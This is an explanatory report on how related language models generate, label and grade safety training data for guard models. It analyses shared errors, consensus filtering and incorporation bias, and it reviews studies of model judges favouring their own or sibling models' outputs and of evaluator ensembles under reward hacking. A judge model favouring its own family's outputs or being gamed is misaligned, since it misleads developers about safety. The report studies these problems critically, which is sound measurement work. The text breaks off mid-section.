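# When related AI models generate, label and grade safety training data

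## Who generates, labels and grades safety data

Safety training data are prompts, conversations and replies that teach a language model which requests to refuse and which replies to avoid. Developers also use them to train guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe prompts or replies. People used to write and label most of this data by hand. Language models now do a large share of both tasks, and another language model often grades the result.

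The models that generate, label and grade safety data are often related. One model may do two of these jobs, or a developer may use an older model to write the data and a newer one to grade it. Related models can have the same blind spots, in which case a good grade partly reflects agreement between the models. How much anyone can trust the grade depends first on which model did which job.

### One item, from taxonomy entry to final score

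Generating, labeling and grading are easiest to see on a single item. For *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a safety test and a guard model for AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. They published the prompts they gave each model.

The item begins as an entry in a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories and definitions that developers use to write, label or grade the data. Liao's team adopted an existing list of 13 categories, including antisocial behaviour, which covers a companion that helps with theft or arson. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 split the categories into 135 narrow "test points", and the team reviewed every one by hand. One test point concerns practical guidance for property crime.

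The generator is the model that writes the prompts, conversations or replies. Here, several models shared that job. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a description of the user, a matching companion character and a two-sentence scenario. For a test point about harmful assistance, it was instructed to make the user ask for that help directly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then played the user. Its instructions included the test point and told it to keep up the pressure if the companion deflected. The companion was played by one of the ten models under test, such as Qwen3-32B, and its instructions did not mention the test point.

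A labeller, which can be a model or a person, marks each item safe or unsafe or assigns it a harm category. A language model that scores another model's output is called a judge. Here Claude Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic, did both jobs. It received the whole dialogue and the test point, gave one verdict and, if the verdict was "unsafe", quoted the offending turn. The team used the verdicts to calculate each companion model's failure rate, which is the share of its dialogues judged unsafe. They then used the same verdicts to make training data. The unsafe example was the dialogue up to and including the earliest turn that Sonnet 5 had cited, and the safe example was the same dialogue without the offending exchange.

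This produced 17,703 examples. The team used 16,846 of them to train a student, meaning a model that learns from a generator's or labeller's output, and the other 857 as the test set. The student, CompanionGuard, was built from Meta's guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B.

An answer key is the label, reference answer or rubric used to grade an output. For these 857 items, the key was again Sonnet 5's verdicts, which no human had verified, although people had agreed closely with Sonnet 5 on a sample of 390 whole dialogues. CompanionGuard matched the key on 73.51% of items. Sonnet 5 matched it on only 72.01% when the team gave it the student's prompt.

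Sonnet 5 wrote the key, yet it disagreed with the key on more than a quarter of the items. The prompts suggest two reasons. As labeller, Sonnet 5 was told to ignore any conduct outside the one target category, while the student's prompt asks about all 13. The labeller also needed to quote only one offence, so it could leave an earlier one unquoted and label an unsafe stretch of dialogue "safe". Both faults would make the key label unsafe items as safe, and the published scores imply that roughly 145 of Sonnet 5's 240 or so mismatches were on items the key labels safe.

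### Degrees of relatedness

Models in a pipeline can be related in three ways. In the closest relationship, a single model does both jobs, as Sonnet 5 did when it labelled the training examples and supplied the exam's answer key. In the second, one model descends from another, either through weights, when developers train an existing model further, or through text, when they train a model on another's output. CompanionGuard descends from Llama Guard through weights and from Claude Sonnet 5 through text. In the loosest relationship, the models belong to the same family, which means they come from one developer and share an architecture, training data or ancestry, as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 do.

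The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that relied mostly on Qwen models. An untuned Qwen model wrote unsafe replies, because safety-trained models rarely would. Several Qwen models voted on the labels. The model being trained was a Qwen3 model, and another Qwen3 model then corrected labels in its training set. Qwen's own translation model translated the data into 15 more languages. The data also included human-written replies and output from models made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. People annotated a validation set, and the voted safety labels scored above 0.9 against it on F1 (the harmonic mean of the share of flagged items that are really unsafe and the share of unsafe items that get flagged). People also annotated one of the test sets.

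Shared origin is only a proxy for similar behaviour, and sometimes a poor one. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) chose model labellers for a safety dataset at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They tried NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4-340B and two models from the French developer Mistral. Nemotron's labels correlated strongly with those of both Mistral models, and the researchers left it out of their chosen combination. A rule that only required different developers would have allowed Nemotron to be paired with either Mistral model.

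### Why developers reuse models

The most obvious reason to use models is that safety training sets have grown too large for people to annotate. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists the training set sizes of published guard models: 13,997 samples for Meta's first Llama Guard in 2023, 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard in 2025, and 2.80 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026. Ghosh's team had about twelve annotators, who produced 86,736 annotations in six months, with three or more per item. At three per item, Qwen3Guard's data would need about 3.6 million annotations, which would take the same twelve people about twenty years.

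Labeling with a model also makes annotations more uniform. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers pooled 1.9 million raw samples from public datasets with different categories and criteria. They then used a single model, GLM-5.1, to annotate the data in one format.

Model judges are also generally cheaper than human labour, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) accept in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper critical of such judges. They also accept that moderation work regularly exposes people to traumatic material, including child sexual abuse, and that automation can look like the ethical choice. But they object that automation takes away precarious workers' income, when better working conditions would address the actual problem. The people who labelled traumatic material for the NVIDIA project were volunteers who signed an "Adult Content Acknowledgement",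 and project leads met each of them regularly to check that they could carry on.

The choice of model also depends on whether it will generate unsafe text and whether its license permits the intended use of its output. To generate unsafe text, *AprielGuard* (ServiceNow, 2025) used Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B and in-house "uncensored" models, while *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used Dolphin, an uncensored version of Mixtral. Ghosh's team wanted data fit for commercial use, so it avoided output from OpenAI's GPT-4, which *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) had relied on heavily.

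These pressures leave few candidate models. Mistral models or their derivatives wrote text for WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, AprielGuard and the Apple guard model, so four datasets from four organisations share a generator family. Testing a student model on another organisation's benchmark therefore does not guarantee that the benchmark's text came from an unrelated model.

### Five published pipelines

The following descriptions of these pipelines come from their developers' own accounts. None of the teams experimentally varied how closely its models were related, so when related models and a high score appear together, something other than the relationship could explain the score.

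| Pipeline | Generator | Labeller | Student | Source of the test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, Rao and colleagues | GPT-4 and a mix of other models | Mainly GPT-4 | WildGuard | Three people per item; people rechecked items where GPT-4 differed |
| Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues | Mistral-7B; Gemma-2-27B for refusals | People for whole dialogues; two Mistral models and Gemma for replies in unsafe ones | Llama-3.1-8B | Own test: people and models, as in training. Also outside tests, one of them WildGuard's |
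| *AprielGuard* | Mixtral-8x7B and in-house models | In effect the instruction to the generator; a judge model and keyword checks remove failures | Reduced version of ServiceNow's Apriel-1.5-15B | Public benchmarks with other teams' labels; an in-house test of AI agents |
| Apple guard model, Ilin and colleagues | Dolphin-Mixtral, from human-written seeds | Initial label, subject to a majority of several unnamed models | Lite-Oute, 300 million parameters | Public benchmarks, including human-labelled ToxicChat and WildGuard |
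| CompanionSafe, Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 3.8 Flash and ten companion models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama-Guard-3-8B | Claude Sonnet 5; also two outside sets of real conversations |

For WildGuard, the oldest of the five, GPT-4 wrote benign prompts and some of the trickier replies, and helped turn plain requests into jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards). It then labelled replies other models had written. Human annotators checked 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of prompt labels, 82% of labels for harm in the reply and 95% of refusal labels. WildGuard has the cleanest test set of the five because three people independently labelled each of its 1,725 prompt–reply pairs, and the majority decided.

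For that test, Rao's team ran GPT-4 on the items after the vote and checked by hand those where its label differed from the human one. People made the final decision, so this is very different from letting GPT-4 grade its own work. But because only these disagreements were rechecked, the process could only change a binary label to match GPT-4's or leave it as it was. It could not catch items that GPT-4 and the annotators both got wrong.

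Aegis 2.0 took its prompts from existing collections and had people label whole dialogues. A dialogue could be labelled unsafe because of the user's request alone, even if the reply was a good refusal. The team therefore had three models, Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B, judge the replies in unsafe dialogues, and used the majority verdict. Two of the three come from the developer of Mistral-7B, the model that wrote most of the replies.

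Ghosh's team chose these three labellers and their prompt by testing several combinations on 2,000 samples and keeping the one whose labels correlated best with WildGuard's. WildGuard had learned largely from GPT-4's labels, so GPT-4's judgement indirectly influenced the dataset through the choice of labellers, even though the team had excluded GPT-4.

The model labels were clearly useful. A student trained with these labels scored an F1 of 0.753 on WildGuard's human-labelled replies, compared with 0.511 when the team copied the dialogue's label onto the reply instead. Results on Aegis 2.0's own test are harder to interpret because the answer key for replies comes partly from the same three models. WildGuard beats the best Llama Guard version by 0.819 to 0.773 on prompts, which carry human labels, and by 0.835 to 0.674 on replies. The wider lead on replies could come from a key chosen for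 its agreement with WildGuard, or from WildGuard's training on refusals, of which Aegis 2.0 contains thousands. Nobody has relabelled the replies by hand to find out.

AprielGuard's training data, about 328,000 examples, are entirely synthetic and have the least human input. ServiceNow asked a generator model for unsafe text in each harm category and discarded refusals and harmless outputs. It took the harm taxonomy from an existing benchmark, SALAD, partly because test datasets were available. On public safety benchmarks AprielGuard scored an F1 of 0.88, level with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting. On ServiceNow's own test of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, it scored 0.86 for safety risks, while the best competitor scored 0.73. Part of that lead is surely real, since ServiceNow trained AprielGuard on agent transcripts. But the test was built to the same design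 as the training data, and the two scores are not enough to determine how much of the lead comes from that.

CompanionGuard also scored lower on outside data. Its F1 for unsafe replies was 77.46 out of 100 against Sonnet 5's labels, but 59.32 on one outside set of real companion conversations and 41.96 on another. It still beat the untrained Llama Guard on both outside sets when Llama Guard used the same policy. The drop shows that the score against Sonnet 5's labels is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. It doesn't measure shared error, because real conversations differ from simulated ones in many ways besides the labeller.

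The Apple team used agreement as a filter. It generated a million queries, half safe and half unsafe, each with a provisional label that it treated as weak. Several language models then voted on whether each query was safe. If a confident majority contradicted the provisional label, the team deleted the query. It also deleted queries labelled unsafe that the voters did not recognise as unsafe. This rule removes many plain mistakes, but not those that the generator and the voters share. It also removes any query that the provisional label gets right and most of the voters get wrong, which is the kind of example a student model would need to outperform the voters.

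### Reliability and validity

The social sciences distinguish reliability from validity, which helps in deciding how much weight to give this agreement. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what it was meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos heavy is reliable but not valid.

Chehbouni and colleagues apply this distinction to model judges. Random error, which changes from one attempt to the next, damages reliability. Systematic error, which pushes every attempt the same way, damages validity. Suppose two labellers score a reply for harm, and write each score as the true value *t* plus a systematic lean *b* plus a random slip *e*. The gap between the two scores is then

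(*t* + *b*₁ + *e*₁) − (*t* + *b*₂ + *e*₂) = (*b*₁ − *b*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

The true value has cancelled out. If the labellers are closely related models with nearly the same lean, the first bracket is close to zero however large that lean is, and a small gap shows only that the random slips are small. *BARRED* (2026), which describes a way to train guard models purely on synthetic data, warns that model-made labels are often noisy. A majority vote helps with noise but doesn't correct a lean that all the voters share.

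Chehbouni's team cites experiments in which adding an apology to unsafe text led safety judges to call it harmless. Two sibling models with that weakness would both make this mistake, and a developer who checked one against the other would find that they agreed on the wrong label.

Developers sometimes conflate agreement between models with correctness. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which describes a guard model for systems that reason over images and text, has three models from different developers vote on labels and states that "consistency guarantees the reliability of annotation labels." This is nearly true by definition if "reliability" means consistency, but it doesn't follow that the labels are correct. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) offers a small counterexample. Its developers had three models mark the unsafe words in a prompt and kept only the words all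 three chose. A student model trained on those labels did substantially worse on human-annotated tests than one trained on labels from the developers' own method.

Researchers usually validate a model judge by showing that its scores correlate with an already accepted measure, which measurement theorists call convergent validity. Ghosh's team did this when it picked labellers by their agreement with WildGuard. The check is only as good as the accepted measure, and it is weaker still if the judge and the measure have a common source. Chehbouni's team adds that the judge can be given a different question from the one the human raters answered. In their example, several groups tested model judges on the same human-rated text summarisation benchmark. The original raters had a definition of "fluency" and a five-point scale, but one later group gave the judge no definition and others changed the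 scale. Sonnet 5's disagreement with its own key looks like the same problem in safety data. The critique also disputes the reliability of judges, citing work in which small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to misclassify up to 100% of them. Among the hazards of using models throughout a pipeline, it lists preference leakage, in which a judge gives excess scores to student models trained on data from itself or related models. The paper is a review and an argument, with no new measurements.

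Agreement between related models still carries some information. Disagreement carries more, because if even closely related models split on an item, its label is probably unstable. *DT-Guard* accordingly marks items with a two-to-one vote as "borderline". When a labeller is accurate, related models that agree with it will mostly agree on the correct label, but their agreement cannot establish that the labeller is accurate.

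Human labels are also imperfect. Ghosh's annotators agreed about 74% of the time. WildGuard's three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 on harm in replies, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A set of sibling models might well agree with each other more closely. But the generator's training didn't shape the human annotators' judgments, so they have less reason to be wrong on the same items as the models.

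## How shared errors change a measured score

When a test scores one model against another model's labels, it counts a mistake as a correct answer if both models make it. If the only labels are safe and unsafe, the effect on the score can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The arithmetic applies to any pair of models, and the percentages in the worked examples are illustrative. Most of the evidence that the effect occurs in practice comes from medicine and from experiments on general tasks, not from safety data.

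### Scoring a student against an imperfect key

Suppose a student is wrong on a share *e*ₛ of the test items, the answer key is wrong on a share *e*ₖ, and both are wrong on a share *e*ₛₖ. The student earns a point whenever it matches the key. They match when both are right. They also match when both are wrong, because each item has only one wrong label.

Both are right on 1 − *e*ₛ − *e*ₖ + *e*ₛₖ of the items. (Subtracting the two error rates removes the jointly wrong items twice, so the last term puts them back once.) Adding the items on which both are wrong gives

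measured accuracy = 1 − *e*ₛ − *e*ₖ + 2*e*ₛₖ.

The student's true accuracy is 1 − *e*ₛ, so the score is off by

measured accuracy − true accuracy = 2*e*ₛₖ − *e*ₖ.

The measured score is too high exactly when the student shares more than half of the answer key's errors. If it shares fewer than half, the score is too low, because the key rejects more right answers than it accepts wrong ones.

Suppose a student is wrong on 20% of items and the answer key is wrong on 10%. If their errors are independent, the student is also wrong on 20% of the items the key gets wrong, so it shares a fifth of the key's errors.

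| Share of the key's errors that the student also makes | Both wrong | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| A fifth (independent errors) | 2% | 74% | 80% |
| Half | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| All | 10% | 90% | 80% |

A student that made no mistakes would also score 90% here, since it would lose a point wherever the key is wrong. So a perfect student and one that gets a fifth of the items wrong would get the same score, as long as the weaker student's mistakes include all of the key's.

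Errors in the key can raise or lower a measured score by at most the key's own error rate, so even a rough estimate of that rate is useful. In WildGuard, for example, human checkers rejected 18% of GPT-4's verdicts on whether replies were harmful. If the checkers were always right, a score against a key made of such labels could be up to 18 points too high or too low.

A student with less than half the key's error rate always scores too low, because it makes too few mistakes to share half of the key's. An imperfect key therefore tends to overstate the scores of weak models and understate those of strong ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, saw this pattern when they used one model's answers as the key to general-knowledge questions.

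Researchers often report a correlation between two models' errors instead of the share of items both get wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the conversion, which in the present notation is

*e*ₛₖ = *e*ₛ*e*ₖ + ρ√[*e*ₛ(1 − *e*ₛ)*e*ₖ(1 − *e*ₖ)],

where ρ is the correlation. In the example the square root is 0.12, so the measured accuracy is 74% plus 24 points times ρ. It reaches the true 80% when ρ is 0.25. A correlation of 0.1 would still leave the score too low, at 76.4%, so correlated errors do not always inflate a score. For comparison, the correlation between models' text verdicts averaged about 0.25 on the false statements that Gorbett's team tested, none of them safety data.

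When harm is rare, overall accuracy can also hide important errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works through a case where 0.1% of content breaks a policy, and a labeller catches 90% of it but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The labeller is right on roughly 99.9% of all items, but about half of the items it flags are innocent. A student model that copied these labels exactly would get a perfect F1 against them, and about half of its flags would be false.

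With several harm categories instead of two labels, the student and the key can both be wrong and still disagree. When both are wrong, the student earns a point only if its category matches the key's.

### What training on the labeller's data does to the score

Suppose the student starts with independent errors and scores 74%. The developer then trains it on data from the same labeller that made the key. The student learns the labeller's patterns, including its mistakes, and its score rises to 90% while its true accuracy stays at 80%.

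In a test of 1,000 items, the untrained student makes 200 mistakes, 20 of which are also in the key. The trained student also makes 200 mistakes, but 100 of them are in the key. Training has fixed 80 of the student's own mistakes and added 80 of the labeller's, so its true accuracy is unchanged. But both changes make its answers match the key more often, so its measured score rises by 160 items, or 16 points.

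This is an extreme case. A real student would probably copy only some of the labeller's errors, and good training data would also fix more mistakes than they introduced. In general,

measured gain = true gain + 2 × (increase in *e*ₛₖ).

When the same key marks a student before and after training, the key's error rate cancels out of the comparison, but the errors the student shares with the key don't, because training changed them. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations of the equivalent problem in medicine, where researchers compare two tests against one imperfect reference. The bias in the difference between the tests was often fairly small. It was strong only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other's did not. That case matches a comparison between a student trained on the labeller's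 data and the same student before training. Comparing two students trained on the same labeller's data is less prone to this bias, provided they learn its errors to a similar degree.

Shared errors can also distort comparisons with other developers' models. A competitor that is 95% accurate, with errors independent of the key's, would score 86% on this test, below the student that is 80% accurate but scores 90%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that applying one estimate of the judge's error rates to both models being compared reversed their ranking in real data from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

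A large enough gain in measured score must include some real improvement. The share of items that both the student and the key get wrong can rise by at most *e*ₖ, the key's error rate, so copying the key's errors can add at most 2*e*ₖ to the score. If a key is wrong on 10% of items and a student gains 30 points against it, at least 10 of those points are real.

### Why agreement cannot reveal accuracy

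How often two models agree is not enough to determine the accuracy of either one, because their verdicts match both when they are right and when they make the same mistake. A model that scores 90% against an answer key that is wrong on 10% of items could have a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%. If the key's error rate is unknown, the range is wider.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove it for judges that give numerical scores. They treat each score as the reply's true quality plus that judge's error. If the true quality were higher by any amount *h* and every judge's error were lower by *h*, all the scores would stay the same, and so would the disagreements between judges. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish an excellent reply from a mediocre one that all the judges overrate equally.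 Afrin and Shihab conclude that developers need an outside measure of quality or some extra assumption. If developers use two outside measures, these should work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, rather than being two closely related language models.

Statisticians can estimate accuracy without an answer key, but they have to make an assumption about the errors. Suppose three labellers mark each item safe or unsafe. Their verdicts can combine in eight ways, and because the frequencies of these combinations add up to 100%, the data provide only seven independent numbers. If the labellers' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns, which are how common unsafe items are and each labeller's sensitivity (the share of unsafe items it flags) and specificity (the share of safe items it passes). Letting each pair's errors correlate, separately for safe and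 unsafe items, adds six more unknowns. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that eight combinations are then too few to determine the unknowns.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) describes how, even with independent errors, there are two solutions for the labellers' accuracy. If "safe" and "unsafe" were swapped in the true labels, labellers that were mostly right would be mostly wrong, but their verdicts would be identical. To choose between the solutions, a researcher has to assume that the labellers do better than chance. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested, in 42 settings, an estimator that relies on this assumption. Where the estimator failed, its estimates were no better than chance at telling correct responses from incorrect ones.

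Independence is the harder assumption to defend for related models. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) gives a method for estimating how far a judge's errors correlate with those of an imperfect key. The method works only if a single common factor accounts for everything the judges' errors share, an assumption the paper calls "load-bearing and untestable". Even a wrong assumption about how errors correlate may be better than ignoring the key's errors. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independent errors biased the results, but much less than treating an imperfect test as the truth.

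Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its reverse. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they share an error, so the rate at which this happens is a minimum for their rate of shared errors. But two models can also both accept the false statement and reject the true one. Neither model then contradicts itself or the other, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts can't distinguish this case from two correct answers. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models accepted, depending on the dataset.

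### What remains after consensus filtering

Developers often keep only the items on which their labellers agree. Suppose two labellers are each wrong on 10% of items, and both are wrong on 5%. They disagree on the 10% of items where exactly one of them is wrong, so the filter keeps 90%. Of the items it keeps, 5.6% have the wrong label (5 out of every 90). The filter cuts the error rate almost in half, but both labellers agree on every remaining error, so disagreement between them can't be used to find those errors.

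| Items both labellers get wrong | Items kept | Wrong labels among the kept items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 10% |

The filter keeps more data as it gets worse at removing errors, so a high share of kept items is not evidence that the data is clean.

Many errors can remain. In three of the datasets that Gorbett's team used for this measurement, between 8% and 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. In a fourth, made up of simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%. The models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so a careful labelling prompt might produce fewer errors. Because the rates varied so much between datasets, a developer can't assume that an error rate measured on one kind of data applies to another.

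Removing the items that labellers disagree on also makes a test set easier, because those items tend to be the hard ones. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives a possible example from medicine. Two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots, which may have left out ambiguous scans, found that it detected every clot and correctly cleared 95% of the patients without one. A third study, which included the ambiguous scans and made the operator decide, found that it detected 70% of clots and correctly cleared 89% of the patients without one.

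Some teams recheck the disagreements instead of deleting them, which corrects only the key's errors that the student doesn't share. Before a recheck, the student that shares half of the key's errors gets an accurate score of 80%. If people recheck every disagreement and always decide correctly, the key's error rate drops from 10% to 5%, but the student's score becomes less accurate, rising to 85%, because the student shares all of the remaining errors. With independent errors, the same procedure would move the score from 74% to 82%, which is closer to the true 80% but now too high. WildGuard's test labels went through this kind of recheck against GPT-4, so the key may favour GPT-4 and perhaps students trained on its labels, though nobody has measured by how much.

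*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) is an example of appropriate caution. A new test for respiratory infections and an established one disagreed on 86 results, so the researchers ran a third test on those specimens. The third test agreed with the new one 55 times and with the established one 31 times. The researchers didn't reclassify any results, because they had run the third test only on disagreements and it was a similar kind of test.

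### Harms missing from the taxonomy

A gap in the harm taxonomy reduces the test's coverage, a problem that better labels can't fix. If a harm isn't on the list, the generator isn't told to write examples of it. The test then contains few or no such items, and the harm affects neither the student's score nor any estimate of the key's error rate.

Suppose the listed harms make up 80% of the unsafe requests a guard model receives in use, and the model catches 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. Its real catch rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. A test that covers only the listed harms would give 90%, even if every label were correct. The rule that a score can be off by no more than the answer key's error rate applies only to the kinds of items in the test. Adding more items from the same categories would make the 90% estimate more precise but no closer to 78%.

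A harm missing from the policy's list can also turn up in the data by accident. A labeller that follows the list marks it safe, and the student does too, so the student's answer counts as correct. People who check the labels against the same list will agree. The labeller, student and checkers have all applied the policy correctly but passed something harmful, so whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants to measure.

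A missing harm is harder to notice when the training and test data use the same taxonomy. AprielGuard borrowed its taxonomy from an existing benchmark, so a harm that the benchmark's developers overlooked could be missing from both the training data and the benchmark's test items.

Kohn and colleagues describe a medical equivalent. A blood test for acute heart failure correctly cleared 76% of the 842 emergency patients who were short of breath for some other reason. Of these patients, 72 were difficult to classify because they had a chronic heart condition that raises the blood marker the test measures. If the study had left them out, the figure would have been about 82%, even though the test was the same.

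### Incorporation bias and criterion contamination

Medical researchers have long had to evaluate new tests against imperfect older ones. Kohn's team gives an example with enough detail to check the formula. Doctors tested 212 patients with severe coughs for whooping cough, and 27 had it. The traditional method, growing the bacteria in a culture, found 8 of the 27. A genetic test found 10, including 5 of the 8 the culture had found. The genetic test's true sensitivity was 10 out of 27, or 37%. A researcher who used the culture as the answer key would have calculated 5 out of 8, or 62.5%.

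The culture missed 19 patients, and the genetic test missed 14 of the same ones. That is well over half, so the formula predicts an inflated score. Measured accuracy is 96.2%, while true accuracy is 92.0%. These figures assume, as the original study did, that neither test gave false positives. Measured accuracy is only about four points too high because most of the patients were healthy, but measured sensitivity is 25 points too high. A developer who reports only accuracy on a test with few unsafe items could miss a similar distortion.

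Kohn's team suggests that two tests can share errors because mild or early cases are hard for both to detect. Subtle harms could likewise lead language models, even unrelated ones, to make the same errors.

A reference standard can also depend directly on the test being evaluated, a problem epidemiologists call incorporation bias. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) discusses a study of scans for children whose brain shunts (tubes that drain excess fluid) might have failed. The study counted a shunt as faulty if the neurosurgeon decided to operate. But the surgeons had almost certainly looked at the scans before deciding, so the scans helped determine the reference standard used to evaluate them.

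Incorporation bias makes a test look better than it is. In the shunt study the scans performed poorly anyway, so the bias could not have created a false success. Worster and Carpenter argue that the bias matters most when the results look excellent. The same reasoning applies to a guard model that scores badly against a related model's key, provided it shares more than half of the key's errors. If it shares fewer, its score may be unfairly low.

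Grading Sonnet 5 against a key made from its own verdicts is close to incorporation bias. A student trained on Sonnet 5's labels didn't help make the key, but it learned from the model that did, so its errors may correlate with the key's. This case is closer to the whooping cough example.

Incorporation can be common where no independent reference is available. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for infections in newborns. In 10 of them, the older test used for comparison was also part of the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* found the same fault in three studies that police forces rely on to justify their drug evaluations. All three used the roadside sobriety test both as the test and as the reference for impairment.

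Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) estimated the average size of incorporation bias, but the estimate is imprecise. They analysed 487 studies of medical tests, 24 of which had this fault. They measured performance by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies with incorporation had an odds ratio 1.4 times as high as the others (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.8). For a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, a factor of 1.4 would raise the measured values to about 83%. The confidence interval corresponds to measured values of about 77% to 87%, so these data are compatible with a substantial bias or with none.

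That estimate can't be applied to language models. It also doesn't cover the more relevant problem of an imperfect reference whose errors correlate with the test's. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) compared the biases measured by two large reviews, including the one by Rutjes and colleagues, and neither review had estimated the bias from correlated errors.

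Psychologists call a related fault criterion contamination. They check whether an aptitude test works by comparing its scores with a criterion, such as training grades or supervisors' ratings. The McGraw Hill textbook *Psychological Testing and Assessment* defines contamination as a state in which the criterion is based, wholly or partly, on the test. For instance, if supervisors see employees' test scores before rating their work, the ratings may follow the scores even if the scores are unrelated to how well people work.

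A strong correlation can therefore be a warning sign. In *When High Validity May Indicate a Faulty Criterion*, Gulliksen (1976) observed that test developers usually accept whatever criterion is available and revise the test to fit it. He pointed to tests that predicted a criterion well when they should have predicted it poorly, and reported that changing the criterion had often reversed such results.

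Language models used as raters have shown a similar effect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' questionnaire descriptions of themselves with ratings of their actual behaviour. Model judges' ratings tended to match the self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Surface features such as length and formatting did not explain the difference. With only the model judges' ratings, the questionnaire would have appeared valid.

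## Experiments on judges grading their own and related models' answers

A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. It shows family preference when it does the same for other models in its family. Either bias would inflate safety grades if the judge or a related model wrote the replies being graded. The evidence in this section comes from controlled experiments on chat, coding, medical advice and story planning. None of the main experiments asked judges to mark replies safe or unsafe.

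### Separating bias from quality

A judge may prefer its own answer because it is biased or because the answer is better, and early studies didn't fully separate the two explanations. Zheng and colleagues (2023) compared model judges with human judges and interpreted a model's extra support for its own answers as bias. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that judges that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) suggested familiarity as the cause, since judges rated predictable text higher than people did. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) describe two errors in such comparisons. Comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers counts real differences in quality as bias, and comparing them with human scores counts general leniency as bias.

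Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to remove quality by subtraction. Let δ be the true quality gap between the judge's own answer and a rival's, and *b* the judge's lean toward itself. The chance that the judge picks its own answer is σ(δ + *b*), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns a score gap into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The team's measure, the DBG score, is the average difference:

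DBG = average of [σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)].

To estimate the unbiased part, the team took a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It tested judges from other model families so that preference leakage would not distort this reference. Subtracting the estimate can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, which was higher than the 50.0% the Llama model gave them but lower than the 54.5% from the reference models. Comparing only the two judges would suggest that Qwen favors its own answers, while comparing Qwen with the reference suggests that it underrates them. The reference is imperfect, as it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on 100 prompts.

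Chen and colleagues also found much higher DBG scores for small judges. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 41.7 points, against 2.1 for one with 14 billion. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but guessing could produce the same pattern. Suppose the small model's answers deserve to win 5% of comparisons with a much larger model's. If the small model picked winners at random, its own answers would win 50%, giving it a DBG score of 45 points without any favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) raised a similar objection to the wider literature. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing the answers.

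Spiliopoulou and colleagues used regression instead. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it is a sibling's) + error.

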